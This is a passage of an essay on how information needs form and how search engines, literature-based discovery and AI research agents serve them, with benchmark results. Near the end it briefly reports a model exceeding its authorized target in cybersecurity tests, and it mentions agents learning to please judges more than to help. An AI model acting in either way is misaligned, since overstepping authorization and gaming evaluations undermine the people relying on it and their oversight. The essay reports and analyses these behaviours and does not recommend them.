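Soergel (1989), in *Important problems in information retrieval*, listed helping users clarify their problem first. He proposed a database of problem types and the kinds of information that help with each. He conceded that it would not cover new and ill-structured problems, which might be the most important ones, but thought some help was better than none. A language model doesn't depend on such a database, so it may help with problems that nobody has catalogued.

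### What a tool can offer

The simplest defence of tools is that people can recognize what they can't describe. Leila could never have asked for the footnote about call centres, but she knew it was interesting when she saw it. A tool can make such encounters more likely by letting people browse. In the 1970s Robert Oddy built a program called THOMAS that worked without queries. It stored documents, authors and subjects as a network, showed the user a document, and used their reaction to adjust its model of the user's interests.

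Relevance feedback also works from reactions, but Bates points out that it assumes a fixed need and only improves the statement of that need. Experiments on feedback don't allow users to change their minds halfway. Engineers can partly address this by giving recent judgments more weight than old ones. The system would then show Leila results about zero-hours contracts within a few clicks, but only after her interest had shifted to them.

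A suggested query could supply a question before the user thinks of it. Suggestions based on what other people typed next will mostly lead to questions that many people already ask. A language model can also suggest unusual ones, such as "Who pays for the time that home workers spend waiting?" Some systems also generate their own subquestions and search for answers to them.

Finally, a tool can prompt users with the questions the librarians asked. Oddy and colleagues recommend asking where someone is in the research process and how the information will help with their next task. The answers would have distinguished the researcher who wanted an overview from the one who wanted a precise match. A question can also change what the person is thinking about. If a model had prompted Leila in week one to say which workers she had in mind, she might have noticed the salaries two weeks earlier.

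### Whether language models ask

In 2025, several groups measured how well language models clarify what users need. Omar Shaikh and colleagues compared models' turns with people's in conversation logs and found that the models were a third as likely to initiate clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request.

Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang gave models problems that each lacked exactly one necessary fact and tested whether they could choose the right question to ask from a list. Leading models did well on school mathematics, but chose correctly only 40 to 50 percent of the time on logic and planning problems. Some chose wrongly on problems they could solve when given every fact, so a model that can solve a problem can't always tell what information is missing from it.

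Other tests supply the information over the course of a conversation. Philippe Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same instructions either all at once or a piece at a time. Performance was 39 percent lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, partly because the models gave an answer too early and then kept relying on it. In a test by Cheng Qian and colleagues, simulated users began with vague goals and revealed their preferences gradually. Even the best models uncovered less than 30 percent of those preferences by asking.

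Asking users for missing details helps. Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents vague versions of real bug reports. The agents were poor at telling vague reports from complete ones, but they solved considerably more problems when they got the missing details from a simulated user.

These scores come from models that were at least a year old by late 2026, so they probably understate what current models can do. A more lasting limitation is that each test had an answer before the conversation began. The experimenters removed a fact or gave a simulated user a list of preferences, and the model had to recover the missing fact or the preferences. In Taylor's terms, this tests whether a model can get from the compromised need back to the formalized one. Leila had no formalized need in week one, so a perfect score wouldn't guarantee that a model could help her. A better test would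 give real students a model for several weeks and have their teachers compare the questions the students ended up with.

### Who forms the need?

When a person's goals already determine what would help, a tool can identify the need for them. Suppose Nora asks a model only for something to do about her knee, and its reply includes a question about whether she takes any medicines. From her goal and her answer, the model can infer that she needs the advice about ACE inhibitors, which she might never have thought to look for.

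Leila's case is harder because her goals leave the choice of question open. If a model had suggested her final question in week one and she had accepted it, it would be pedantic to insist that she formed the need and the model merely helped. Teachers often give students questions. *Information Search Process* describes a "zone of intervention", the range of things a person can do with guidance but can't do alone, or can do alone only with difficulty. Some of the library users who never found a focus may have been in that zone, and a suggestion might have been enough to help them find one.

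But the model could have suggested fifty other questions that were just as good. A better model might improve the list, but it couldn't identify which question was Leila's, because none of them was hers yet. One becomes hers when she chooses it, and the tool then has a definite question to track. So a tool can supply the content of a need, but the person still has to adopt it.

This concedes less to Dreyfus than it may seem. The librarian who ended up searching for rat repellents probably had no more at stake than a search engine would, but could talk with someone who could answer, which a page of ten links doesn't allow. Premise 4 therefore gets some support in the case of unformed needs, but only from tools that can ask questions and remember the answers, which is more than the search engines in premise 3 had to do.

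Leila could also tell the model to choose for her. With fifty good questions available, even a random pick probably wouldn't hurt her grade, though she might lose interest after a few weeks. The town council couldn't settle its question that way, because if the tool treated the pipeline as a matter of cost, the members who live next to the pipeline would have good reason to object.

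## Relevant connections that no one has asked about

Leila's need was vague at first, but she could recognize a good question. Sometimes two published findings bear on each other, but nobody can recognize the connection because nobody has read both. In 1986 Don Swanson, whose doubts about automatic search Dreyfus cited, named such connections "undiscovered public knowledge". They are a harder test of premise 4 than any query, because nobody has asked about them.

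### Fish oil and cold fingers

Patrick Wilson wrote in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance* (1977) that "much of what is known may be known to no one at all", because a discovery stays in print after its last reader has died. Bawden's *Forgotten and undiscovered knowledge* mentions important information that was found only in an out-of-date reference book, which had survived largely by chance.

Swanson was more interested in knowledge published in pieces that nobody has put together. In the simplest case, one group of articles shows that A affects B, another shows that B affects C, and nobody has considered whether A affects C. *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge* (Spasser, 1997) describes the two literatures as logically related but "bibliographically noninteractive", which means roughly that they don't cite each other and other articles don't cite them together.

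Swanson's own example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. He compared 34 articles about the syndrome with 25 about fish oil in the diet, and found three links:

| Link (B) | What fish oil (A) does | What happens in Raynaud's (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood viscosity, or thickness | lowers it | it is often high |
| Clumping of platelets, the cells that start clots | reduces it | it is often increased |
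| Narrowing of blood vessels | reduces it | vessels narrow too readily |

This suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. The conclusion doesn't follow by logic alone, because a treatment can change something that accompanies a disease without affecting the disease itself, as when paracetamol lowers a fever without curing flu. Three links are stronger evidence than one, but these three aren't independent, because clumping platelets release substances that narrow blood vessels.

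Swanson published the medical argument in 1986. In a later letter, he reported that Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College had tested fish oil in a controlled trial. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes how the researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or olive oil, without patients or doctors knowing who was getting which. The fish-oil group took 12 capsules a day. After six weeks, these patients could spend about 46 minutes in the cold before an attack, compared with 31 minutes at the start.

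Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying disease, seemed to benefit. Five of the 11 who took fish oil stopped having attacks in the cold test, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. If fish oil made no difference, at least five of the six patients whose attacks stopped would still be in the fish-oil group about one time in eight by chance. The trial is therefore modest evidence for the treatment. It is better evidence for Swanson's more general claim that unconnected literatures can be a source of new knowledge, because the articles did contain a hypothesis worth testing.

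### Why a search would have missed it

None of the evidence that search engines use would have connected fish oil with Raynaud's. The fish-oil articles didn't contain the word "Raynaud's", so a query for it wouldn't have matched them. Articles on one subject didn't cite articles on the other, so an engine had no links between them to count. Click records wouldn't have helped either, since nobody looking for one subject had reason to choose an article on the other. A search for both terms would have confirmed that the combination was new, but only someone who already had the hypothesis would have tried it.

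A search for *blood viscosity* could have found articles of both kinds, but mixed in with articles on many other diseases and foods. Swanson had to pick out these two and notice that the effects were opposite, so one might cancel the other. He also judged that thick blood was plausibly a cause of the disease and not just a symptom, and checked that nobody had suggested the connection before. He was a physicist by training and had no medical degree, so he mostly contributed a willingness to read two literatures that specialists read separately.

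He later worked with the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser on a program called Arrowsmith. The user names two subjects, and the program lists words and phrases that appear both in titles of articles on one and in titles of articles on the other. This saves a lot of reading, but a person still has to choose the subjects and decide which shared terms are meaningful.

### Relevant to whose question?

*Subjective versus Objective Relevance in Bibliographic Retrieval Systems* (Swanson, 1986) distinguishes two senses of relevance. Subjective relevance depends on the judgement of the person who made the request. Objective relevance is a logical relation between a request and a document, which can exist before anyone notices it. The fish-oil articles can be relevant in this second sense even if nobody has asked for them.

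Patrick Wilson's definition of situational relevance suggests a way to make the second sense exact, although Swanson didn't put it like this. Let *h* be the hypothesis that fish oil relieves Raynaud's, and *e* the finding that fish oil makes blood less viscous. If *K* is one person's other beliefs, as in Wilson's definition, *e* may be irrelevant to a reader who knows nothing about the blood of Raynaud's patients. But if *K* is everything in print apart from *e*, then

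P(*h* | *e*, *K*) > P(*h* | *K*)

The finding was relevant to *h* in this sense as soon as both literatures existed, whoever had read them.

The formula still requires someone to choose *h*. Any two literatures jointly support countless conclusions, nearly all of them useless. Fish oil mattered because people with Raynaud's wanted fewer attacks. They had a real need in Mizzaro's sense, even though none of them had perceived it as a need for articles about fish oil or asked for any.

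One could also say that the need belonged to a field, since rheumatologists have a standing question about what relieves Raynaud's. This is partly shorthand, because patients are the ones who need relief. But it is useful, since the question outlasts any one patient or researcher, and an answer found today may help someone who falls ill in ten years.

Objective relevance is therefore still relative to a need, but not necessarily the need of someone who is searching. Premise 1 can allow for this if "a particular person" becomes "someone, now or later". The problem is that almost any document might help someone eventually, which was Fairthorne's worry about admitting every point of view. A useful system has to estimate how likely a connection is to be true and how much it would help.

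### Far more connections than anyone can test

The US National Library of Medicine indexes articles under about 30,000 main subject headings, which can form some 450 million pairs. Many of these pairs share at least one linking term, and words like *blood* and *patient* connect almost everything in medicine. If Raynaud's occurs in articles with 200 other terms, and each of those occurs with 300 more, up to 60,000 paths lead from this one disease.

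Even a very accurate filter would leave too many candidates. Suppose a program proposes 100,000 connections, of which 100 are good. A filter that accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the others will pass 90 good connections and 4,995 bad ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the accepted connections are good, and identifying them could take a clinical trial for each candidate.

Literature-based discovery, the field that grew out of Swanson's work, has several ways of ranking candidates. The simplest is to count the linking terms and give rare ones more weight, so *viscosity* counts for more than *blood*. Other programs keep only paths of a promising type, such as from a disease to a bodily function to a drug. Some extract the direction of each effect, and would rank fish oil above a food that made blood thicker. Others use connections that researchers made in the past to predict which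 missing ones are most likely to come next.

These rankings are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of undiscovered connections. Researchers have often tested whether a program can rediscover the link between fish oil and Raynaud's from articles published before 1986. This test is weak when the designers know the answer, and even weaker for a language model whose training data describes Swanson's work.

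A better method gives a program only the articles published up to a certain year and checks its suggestions against later ones. If 20 of its top 100 pairs appear together in articles from the next five years, its precision is 0.20. But this method favors obvious next steps, and it counts a good suggestion as a mistake if it points to a connection that researchers still haven't noticed, the kind Swanson was looking for.

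In 2025 Yujie Liu and colleagues published ResearchBench, a test based on papers from 2024. A model gets a research question and a list of other papers, and has to pick the papers whose ideas the researchers combined to answer the question. GPT-4o found just under half of them when it could choose only 4 percent of the list. Random choice would have found 4 percent. So even a model that was old by late 2026 had considerable skill at spotting unexpected connections, at least when people provided the question and a short list containing the answer.

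Google's AI co-scientist, which Juraj Gottweis and colleagues described in 2025, generates its own hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament. A language model compares two hypotheses, often through a simulated debate, and the winner gains points under chess's Elo rating system. In standard Elo, a hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 in about 76 percent of comparisons.

A high rating means that a model judged the arguments convincing, but they may still be false. Google's team found that higher-rated answers to a set of hard science questions were more often correct. This is encouraging, but those questions had known answers.

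In one trial, the system's first choice matched an unpublished finding by José Penadés's group at Imperial College London that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of different viruses. The system had been given an earlier paper by the group, which reported that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. Penadés said that the parts of the answer were all in print and that the system had put them together. The result resembles Swanson's discoveries, except that Penadés had asked the question.

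### A repeat that an agent noticed

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that came from raw data instead of articles. Its scientists had given Claude one instruction, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions in which one agent worked on a task and another reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

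One report came from a digression. An agent was reading the DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic calls the new system ART.

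Ordinary software for such searches sorts what it finds by features that people chose in advance, so it misses any oddity outside them, as Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. A human expert can notice such an oddity but has no time to read billions of sequences. This is the same problem as the hay at Dreyfus's racetrack. The AI agent found the repeats without being told to look for them.

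But repeats beside a gene had some precedent. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how scientists first noticed CRISPR itself as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. That history is in the training data of any model trained on biology. The instruction also pointed in a promising direction, because biologists already knew that the genes for these enzymes often sit beside partner genes and DNA that bacteria copy into RNA.

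It isn't clear yet whether the agents selected something important. Laboratory tests showed that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs, so the repeats probably have a function. As of mid-October, nobody knew what that function was, and Anthropic's team had not shown that the enzyme was active.

### How much people had guided the search

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist, says he had already found the enzyme system. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that he and his colleagues had studied it for four years without publishing their results. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that they had also discussed their work with Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description, had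 not trained Claude on what users typed, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

Mestre told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding". He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he can't prove that it did. *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026) reports that he thinks prior knowledge and human direction probably played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems do "grunt work" well when experts direct them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought something had changed, because an agent had taken a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data.

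Three claims are easy to confuse here. If Mestre's account is right, the agents were not the first to find ART, but they could still have found it independently. If Claude had learned of it from his notes, the agents would have been repeating a human judgement, and the case would not be evidence of their own ability to select. Anthropic's statement, if accurate, rules out the most direct way that could have happened. Even without a leak, if the result came mostly from the scientists' instruction, the agents deserve less credit than the company gave them.

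The transcripts help most with the last of these. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude noticed the repeats by examining the DNA directly, and traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. So people seem to have chosen where to look, and the agent seems to have chosen what to examine there. Outside scientists could check this more easily if Mestre's team published its dated notes and Anthropic published everything it tried before the successful run.

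### Can only living things define a problem?

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that no algorithm could do what Sudre describes. They build on the work of one of the authors, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, who uses "relevance realization" for the process by which a living thing comes to pick out what matters to it. Their argument has roughly these premises:

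1. Living things face a "large world", in which few problems are well defined. An algorithm works in a "small world" of fixed symbols and rules, in which every problem is well defined already.
2. Rules of inference work only on well-defined problems, so an agent in a large world must first turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. That requires relevance realization.
3. What is relevant to an agent depends on its goals and on whether the situation helps or hinders them.
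4. Only living things have goals of their own, since they must constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive. The purposes of a machine come from outside it.
5. An organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it keep changing one another, in a way that no algorithm can completely capture.

They conclude that only organisms, from bacteria to people, can solve the problem of relevance, and that algorithms "never even encounter it".

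The third and fourth premises extend Charles Taylor's point about concerns to all living things. They may well be true, but they are about what is relevant *to the agent*. To show that a search engine can't find what is relevant to Nora, the argument would also need the premise that something can select what is relevant to others only by first selecting what is relevant to itself.

Swanson's case raises another problem for the argument. He was alive and had goals, but his survival didn't depend on treating Raynaud's. Jaeger and his co-authors can reply that all human interests ultimately grew out of the need to stay alive. Even if that's true, it doesn't explain why Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's when the specialists, who also needed to stay alive, did not.

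A problem can be stated in a fixed set of symbols and still be ill-defined, so the first premise needs more support. English has 26 letters, just as DNA has four, and the town council can use them to describe its muddle about the pipeline. A language model given that description has a finite string of symbols and an ill-defined problem. "Find new systems" was also fairly ill-defined, because nobody had said what would count as a system worth reporting. The agent turned it into narrower questions, such as how many repeats there were and whether anyone had described them.

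Jaeger and his co-authors have an answer to this. They say algorithms can't identify problems that their rules don't contain "explicitly or implicitly", and Claude's training on biology might count as containing this one implicitly. But if everything a model could work out from its training counts as implicit, then a biologist's education would implicitly contain the problem too, and no discovery by a machine could be a counterexample to their claim.

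Vervaeke's account of how organisms realize relevance also includes a part that machines can share, opponent processing, in which competing strategies such as sticking with what works and trying something new hold each other in check. The rule for showing untested search results makes this kind of trade-off using one square root and a logarithm. The fifth premise, that no algorithm captures the whole process, may still be right, since that rule can't stop optimizing for clicks on its own. But a tool doesn't need the whole process to be useful, and Jaeger and his co-authors accept that algorithms can imitate parts of it.

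Their argument is strongest on where the goals come from. Nothing in a virus's DNA makes a gene-editing tool desirable. Biologists wanted such tools, Anthropic's scientists chose enzymes that might lead to one, and when the agent called the DNA "spectacular", its judgment followed what biologists have found exciting before. A harder test would give agents the same database without mentioning any enzyme, then ask biologists to grade the agents' reports alongside human-written ones without telling them which were which.

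## Research agents that write their own queries

A research agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides what to look for next, just as the agents that found the repeats in a virus's DNA chose what to examine next. A search engine leaves most of that work to the person searching, so research agents more directly test premise 4, that what works for search extends to open-ended problems.

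### From a request to a report

Suppose the clerk of the town council asks an agent for a report on what to do about the ageing gas pipeline under Mill Street. The run might go like this:

| Step | What happens | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The clerk asks for the report. | nothing yet |
| Plan | The agent lists the pipe's condition, the cost of replacing it and the council's legal duties. | which questions the report will answer |
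| Query | It searches for how often old gas pipes fail. | which words to use for one of those questions |
| Reading | It opens three of the ten results and copies out two passages. | which results to open and what to keep |
| Gap | It notes that the risk depends on the pipe's material, which the clerk didn't mention. | what is missing |
| Next query | It searches the council's old minutes for the contract to lay the pipe. | where the missing fact is likely to be |
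| Stop | It ends the search after thirty queries. | when it has enough |
| Report | It puts the cost first and leaves out two findings. | what the council will read |

With a search engine, the clerk would have made nearly all these decisions herself. The agent still relies on an engine to rank the results of each query, but it makes every other choice after the request. The plan matters most because it sets the standard for the later steps. For example, if the council digs up Mill Street, the shopkeepers there will lose weeks of trade. But a page about compensating them isn't relevant to any of the agent's three questions, so the agent will probably skip it, however well it searches.

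The program behind such a loop can be very simple. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instructs a model to reason each time it gets new information, and to write a query between two markers if it lacks some knowledge. A separate program detects the markers, sends the query to a search engine and pastes the top three passages into the text, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model marks an answer or reaches its limit on actions. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a note that the action was incorrect, and the model tries again.

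### Useful to the model

In this loop, the model reads the documents and the clerk reads only the report. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, argue that search systems for language models therefore need a different standard. A document counts as useful if it improves the model's answer, whether or not it is on the topic of the query. If *q* is the question and *S* is the set of documents the model already has, one can write the usefulness of another document *d* as

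P(correct answer | *q*, *S*, *d*) − P(correct answer | *q*, *S*)

Suppose the agent needs to know whether the council must replace the pipeline by 2030. An invented law says that towns must replace all iron gas pipes laid before 1960 by that date. A newspaper article describes the council's quarrels about the pipeline, but gives neither its age nor its material. A museum's page about a street photographer includes a picture from 1957 of workmen laying an iron gas main in Mill Street. The model's chances of answering correctly might be:

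| Documents the model has | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| the law | 0.50 |
| the law and the newspaper article | 0.50 |
| the museum's page | 0.50 |
| the law and the museum's page | 0.95 |

The newspaper article is on topic but adds nothing. The museum's page is about photography, but it supplies the missing step and raises the chance by 0.45 if the model also has the law. Neither document helps without the other, so a system that tested each one separately would reject both. Zhang and colleagues note that most existing methods judge documents separately, because this makes labelling and training easier.

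This is close to Cooper's logical definition of relevance, except that usefulness also depends on the reader. A model that learned the law in training needs only the museum's page, while a weaker model might have both documents and fail to combine them.

Zhang and colleagues also write about a model's "information needs". This is consistent with premise 1, because the model needs the museum's page only to answer the council's question, just as the plumber needs a wrench only for the job. If the council dropped the question, the model would no longer need the page.

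The model and the person may still need different documents. If the model already has the text of the law from training, retrieving it adds nothing to the answer and it is worthless by this measure, but a council member might want to read it before voting.

### Training by reward

Jin and colleagues trained their model by reinforcement learning, which makes the choices in a model's successful attempts more likely. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. One of the two methods they tried compares several attempts at the same question. If two out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the text of the right attempts, including their queries, more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely.

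Nobody has to tell the model which documents are relevant. A query counts as good if it tends to lead to correct answers, so the reward measures usefulness indirectly. Each attempt also contains the passages the search engine returned, but Jin and colleagues excluded these from the training calculation because the model hadn't written them. Including the passages lowered the average score from 43 to 34 percent.

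The 43 percent is an average over seven sets of questions, for a model with seven billion parameters. A comparable model scored 30 percent when given three passages found by using the question itself as the query. A model trained similarly but without searching scored 28 percent. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, the model trained with search scored 20 percent and the model given a single search scored 6 percent. The model trained with search also learned to search more often, although it got no reward for searching.

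A reward for matching an answer key can stand in for a user's need because someone has already asked a question and established what would answer it. If the key is right and the person wants only the answer, anything that makes a match more likely also helps that person. But matching is an imperfect measure, since an attempt that ends in "seven" gets no reward if the key has "7", and a lucky guess after thirty useless searches gets the same reward as a well-researched answer.

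After training, the agent no longer gets the reward, but it has an assigned goal of answering the user's question. Unlike the search engine that gave Nora the same ten results twice, it can respond to a failed query by trying different words or another source, or by looking for a fact that implies the answer.

### When there is no answer key

The council's request has no answer key, so people who train or test agents on such requests often use a rubric instead, a list of things a good report should contain or do. *DRACO* (2026) takes its tasks from requests people made to Perplexity's research agent, reworded to protect their privacy. According to the paper, most tests of this kind have rubrics designed by experts, and automatic scoring is cheaper but may miss distinctions a specialist would make. *DeepResearch Bench* has 100 tasks written by experts in 22 fields. It grades each report against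 a reference report, using criteria that vary with the task, and separately measures how many useful citations the report has and how accurate they are.

A rubric makes grading more consistent, but only because an expert has already decided part of what is relevant. An expert who gives two points for comparing the costs of repair and replacement has decided that cost is relevant, which the council members dispute. A high score then means that the agent's idea of a good report matched the expert's.

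Another substitute is preference, where a judge compares two pieces of work and picks the better one without having to list the reasons in advance. The results can differ from those of a rubric. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives both a rubric score and an Elo rating for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. The Elo rating comes from comparing pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have almost the same rubric score, 61.2 and 61.5 percent, but Opus has an Elo rating of 1,800 and Fable 1,669. In standard Elo, that difference means Opus should win about 68 percent of their comparisons.

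The comparisons seem to reward something the rubric leaves out, which could be sound judgement about what to include or a pleasant layout. Training on preferences therefore has the same weakness as training on clicks, since an agent may learn to produce what judges like rather than what would help them.

### Questions with known answers

The best agents now do very well at finding definite answers. BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 91.5 percent, compared with 90.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

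BrowseComp asks for one obscure fact at a time, while *WideSearch* requires an agent to collect many. It has 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Its main score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds 60 of 100 items and returns no wrong ones has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so its F1 is 0.75. In a comparison that OpenRouter updated on August 11, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, 84.0 percent, with a search budget of 25 turns.

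WANDR, a newer test, grades agents without an answer key. gmagazine describes 500 tasks that each call for a set of records with evidence, such as a list of companies with their owners and financing. The grader opens the pages the agent cited and checks whether they support each record. On what Anthropic calls the relaxed score, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 82.1 percent and its predecessor 68.7. So a meaningful grade doesn't always require a known answer. But each task still specifies which records qualify, and the council has no such specification for the contents of its report.

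### The Remote Labor Index

The client's acceptance is a third substitute for an answer key, and it comes closest to what people want from paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's work as what they had paid for. It uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project time was 11.5 hours, and the median cost was $200. The agent gets the brief and any accompanying files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's, and the agent passes if most of them find that it fulfils the brief at least as well.

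Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could satisfy a rubric and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. Even people who knew the brief and had a finished example couldn't write down everything that mattered.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's table also lists 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9 for Claude Fable 5.1.

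That is a large rise in thirteen months, but some of it probably came from agents handing in complete files that open, rather than from better judgement about relevance. In 2025, about 18 percent of the agents' submissions had corrupted files and 36 percent were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The judges' reliability is also less certain than their agreement rate suggests. Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time on whether work passed, but when nearly everything fails, judges will agree on most of it by chance. Two judges who each accepted 2.5 percent of the work at random would agree on about 95 percent of it (0.975² + 0.025²). Comparisons between two agents' submissions give a better indication of reliability. Judges agreed 56.9 percent of the time on which submission was better or whether they were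 equally good, compared with about 33 percent expected by chance. The best agent now passes on two projects in five, so agreement on passes and failures would be worth measuring again.

The projects are open-ended in that nobody could fully specify an acceptable result in advance, but the question was already settled. The professionals who supplied the briefs had finished the work, so a brief could include things they had learned only by asking the client. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that require interaction with a client. Neither Leila's paper in its first week nor the pipeline would have qualified.

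### Gwern's argument for agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outperform tools both at supplying information and at getting things done. One reason is that a system that chooses its own data can look where it expects to learn most, instead of reading more about what it can already predict.

Choosing which items to examine can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a new clerk took over partway through a 1,024-page ledger, so the handwriting changes. Someone can find the new clerk's first page in ten looks by opening the ledger in the middle, seeing which clerk wrote that page, and repeating this with the half that contains the change. Someone who gets ten random pages will still have about 170 possible pages left on average. In problems like this, the number of random pages needed grows in proportion to the desired precision, while the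 number of chosen pages grows only with the logarithm of that precision.

The essay also gives a "trivial proof" that an agent can do at least as well as any tool. An agent can always answer without acting, so it can match a tool where acting doesn't help and beat it where acting does. Branwen adds that the agent must have enough data to learn which case it is in. This is a serious condition, because the proof is about the best possible agent and we can infer little from it about the agents people have built.

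*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test of the claim about choosing. It pairs 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which people verified the evidence needed for each answer. We can therefore compare what a search engine finds when given the whole question as a single query with what GPT-5 finds when it writes its own queries for the same engine. GPT-5 wrote 22 or 23 queries per question on average and saw five results for each, so it saw at most about 110 to 115 documents per question.

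| Search engine | Evidence in the top 100 results for the whole question | Evidence GPT-5 found with its own queries |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 4.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (comparing vectors) | 47.7% | 79.0% |

The agent found far more evidence in about the same number of results. With the vector engine, even the top 1,000 results for the whole question contained only 76.7 percent of the evidence. This strongly supports Branwen. However, BrowseComp questions combine several clues, which a program could split into separate queries before reading any results. Some of the improvement may come from this splitting rather than from deciding what to look for next.

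Other results from the same study are a reason not to take the proof too literally. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5 percent of the questions correctly when Chen and colleagues gave it all the evidence, but only 35.4 percent when it had to search with the better engine. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83.3 and 10.4 percent. Both models were much better at using evidence than at finding it. Being free to choose what to read helped little when a model hadn't learned to use that freedom. Qwen3-32B could search as often as it liked, but it averaged fewer than one search per question. A version of Search-R1 trained on easier questions averaged fewer than two and also scored about 10 percent.

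These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the BrowseComp scores suggest that newer ones have largely learned this skill. So the evidence favours Branwen on questions with a definite answer, but it doesn't show that agents are better at working out what a person wants to know. An agent can find the museum's photograph by searching more, but it can't learn that way whether the council cares more about money or safety.

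The essay's other argument is economic. If a person checking the output takes half of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the whole process, so there is pressure to remove the person. Branwen also points out that people using Google Maps want to arrive without driving, rather than to get directions. This argument works well for driving but less well for research, where the person often does want the information. For example, the council asked for a report, and most of its members would object if the agent ordered the new pipe.

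### An extension of the search engine

An agent could in principle work without a search engine. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the BrowseComp-Plus collection as ordinary files, with commands for finding exact strings and reading the lines around them. The model answered 80.0 percent of the questions, compared with 69.0 percent with the vector engine, and at lower cost.

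The improvement came mostly from what the agent did with documents after finding them. It got 176 questions right only when it searched the files. For 142 of these, the agent with the search engine had also found at least one document containing the answer, but hadn't made good use of it. In a test with a smaller model, searching the files found 28 percent of such documents, compared with 57 percent for the vector engine, but led to more correct answers.

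The advantage depends on the size of the collection. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5 percent, and 20 of the runs reached the limit on tool use. Scanning every document for each query works for a folder of office documents, but searching the web still requires an index. Research agents that use the web therefore rely on search engines and are unlikely to replace them soon.

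Research agents have an assigned goal, unlike a search engine, which has none once its weights are fixed. This difference matters for safety as well as for definitions. A search engine that can't find a good page returns bad ones and stops, but an agent that can't reach its goal may try methods that nobody intended. When OpenAI tested models on difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent that can only search and read has far fewer ways to overstep. It resembles Karnofsky's tool, which could also take safe actions to get data.

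Relevance can still be judged by the user's need when an agent writes its own queries. The museum's page is relevant to the agent's question about the law, that question is relevant to the clerk's request, and the request serves the council's ends. The agent doesn't need a concern of its own for any of this. But whenever it replaces one question with another, the new question may not be relevant to the request. If it takes a request about the pipeline to be about saving money, it may select excellent documents for a question the council didn't ask.

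According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In the council's case, the best time to ask is before the first search, when the agent's plan is three lines long and any shopkeeper on Mill Street could see what it leaves out. The same omission would be much harder to notice in a finished report, which might cite forty sources.
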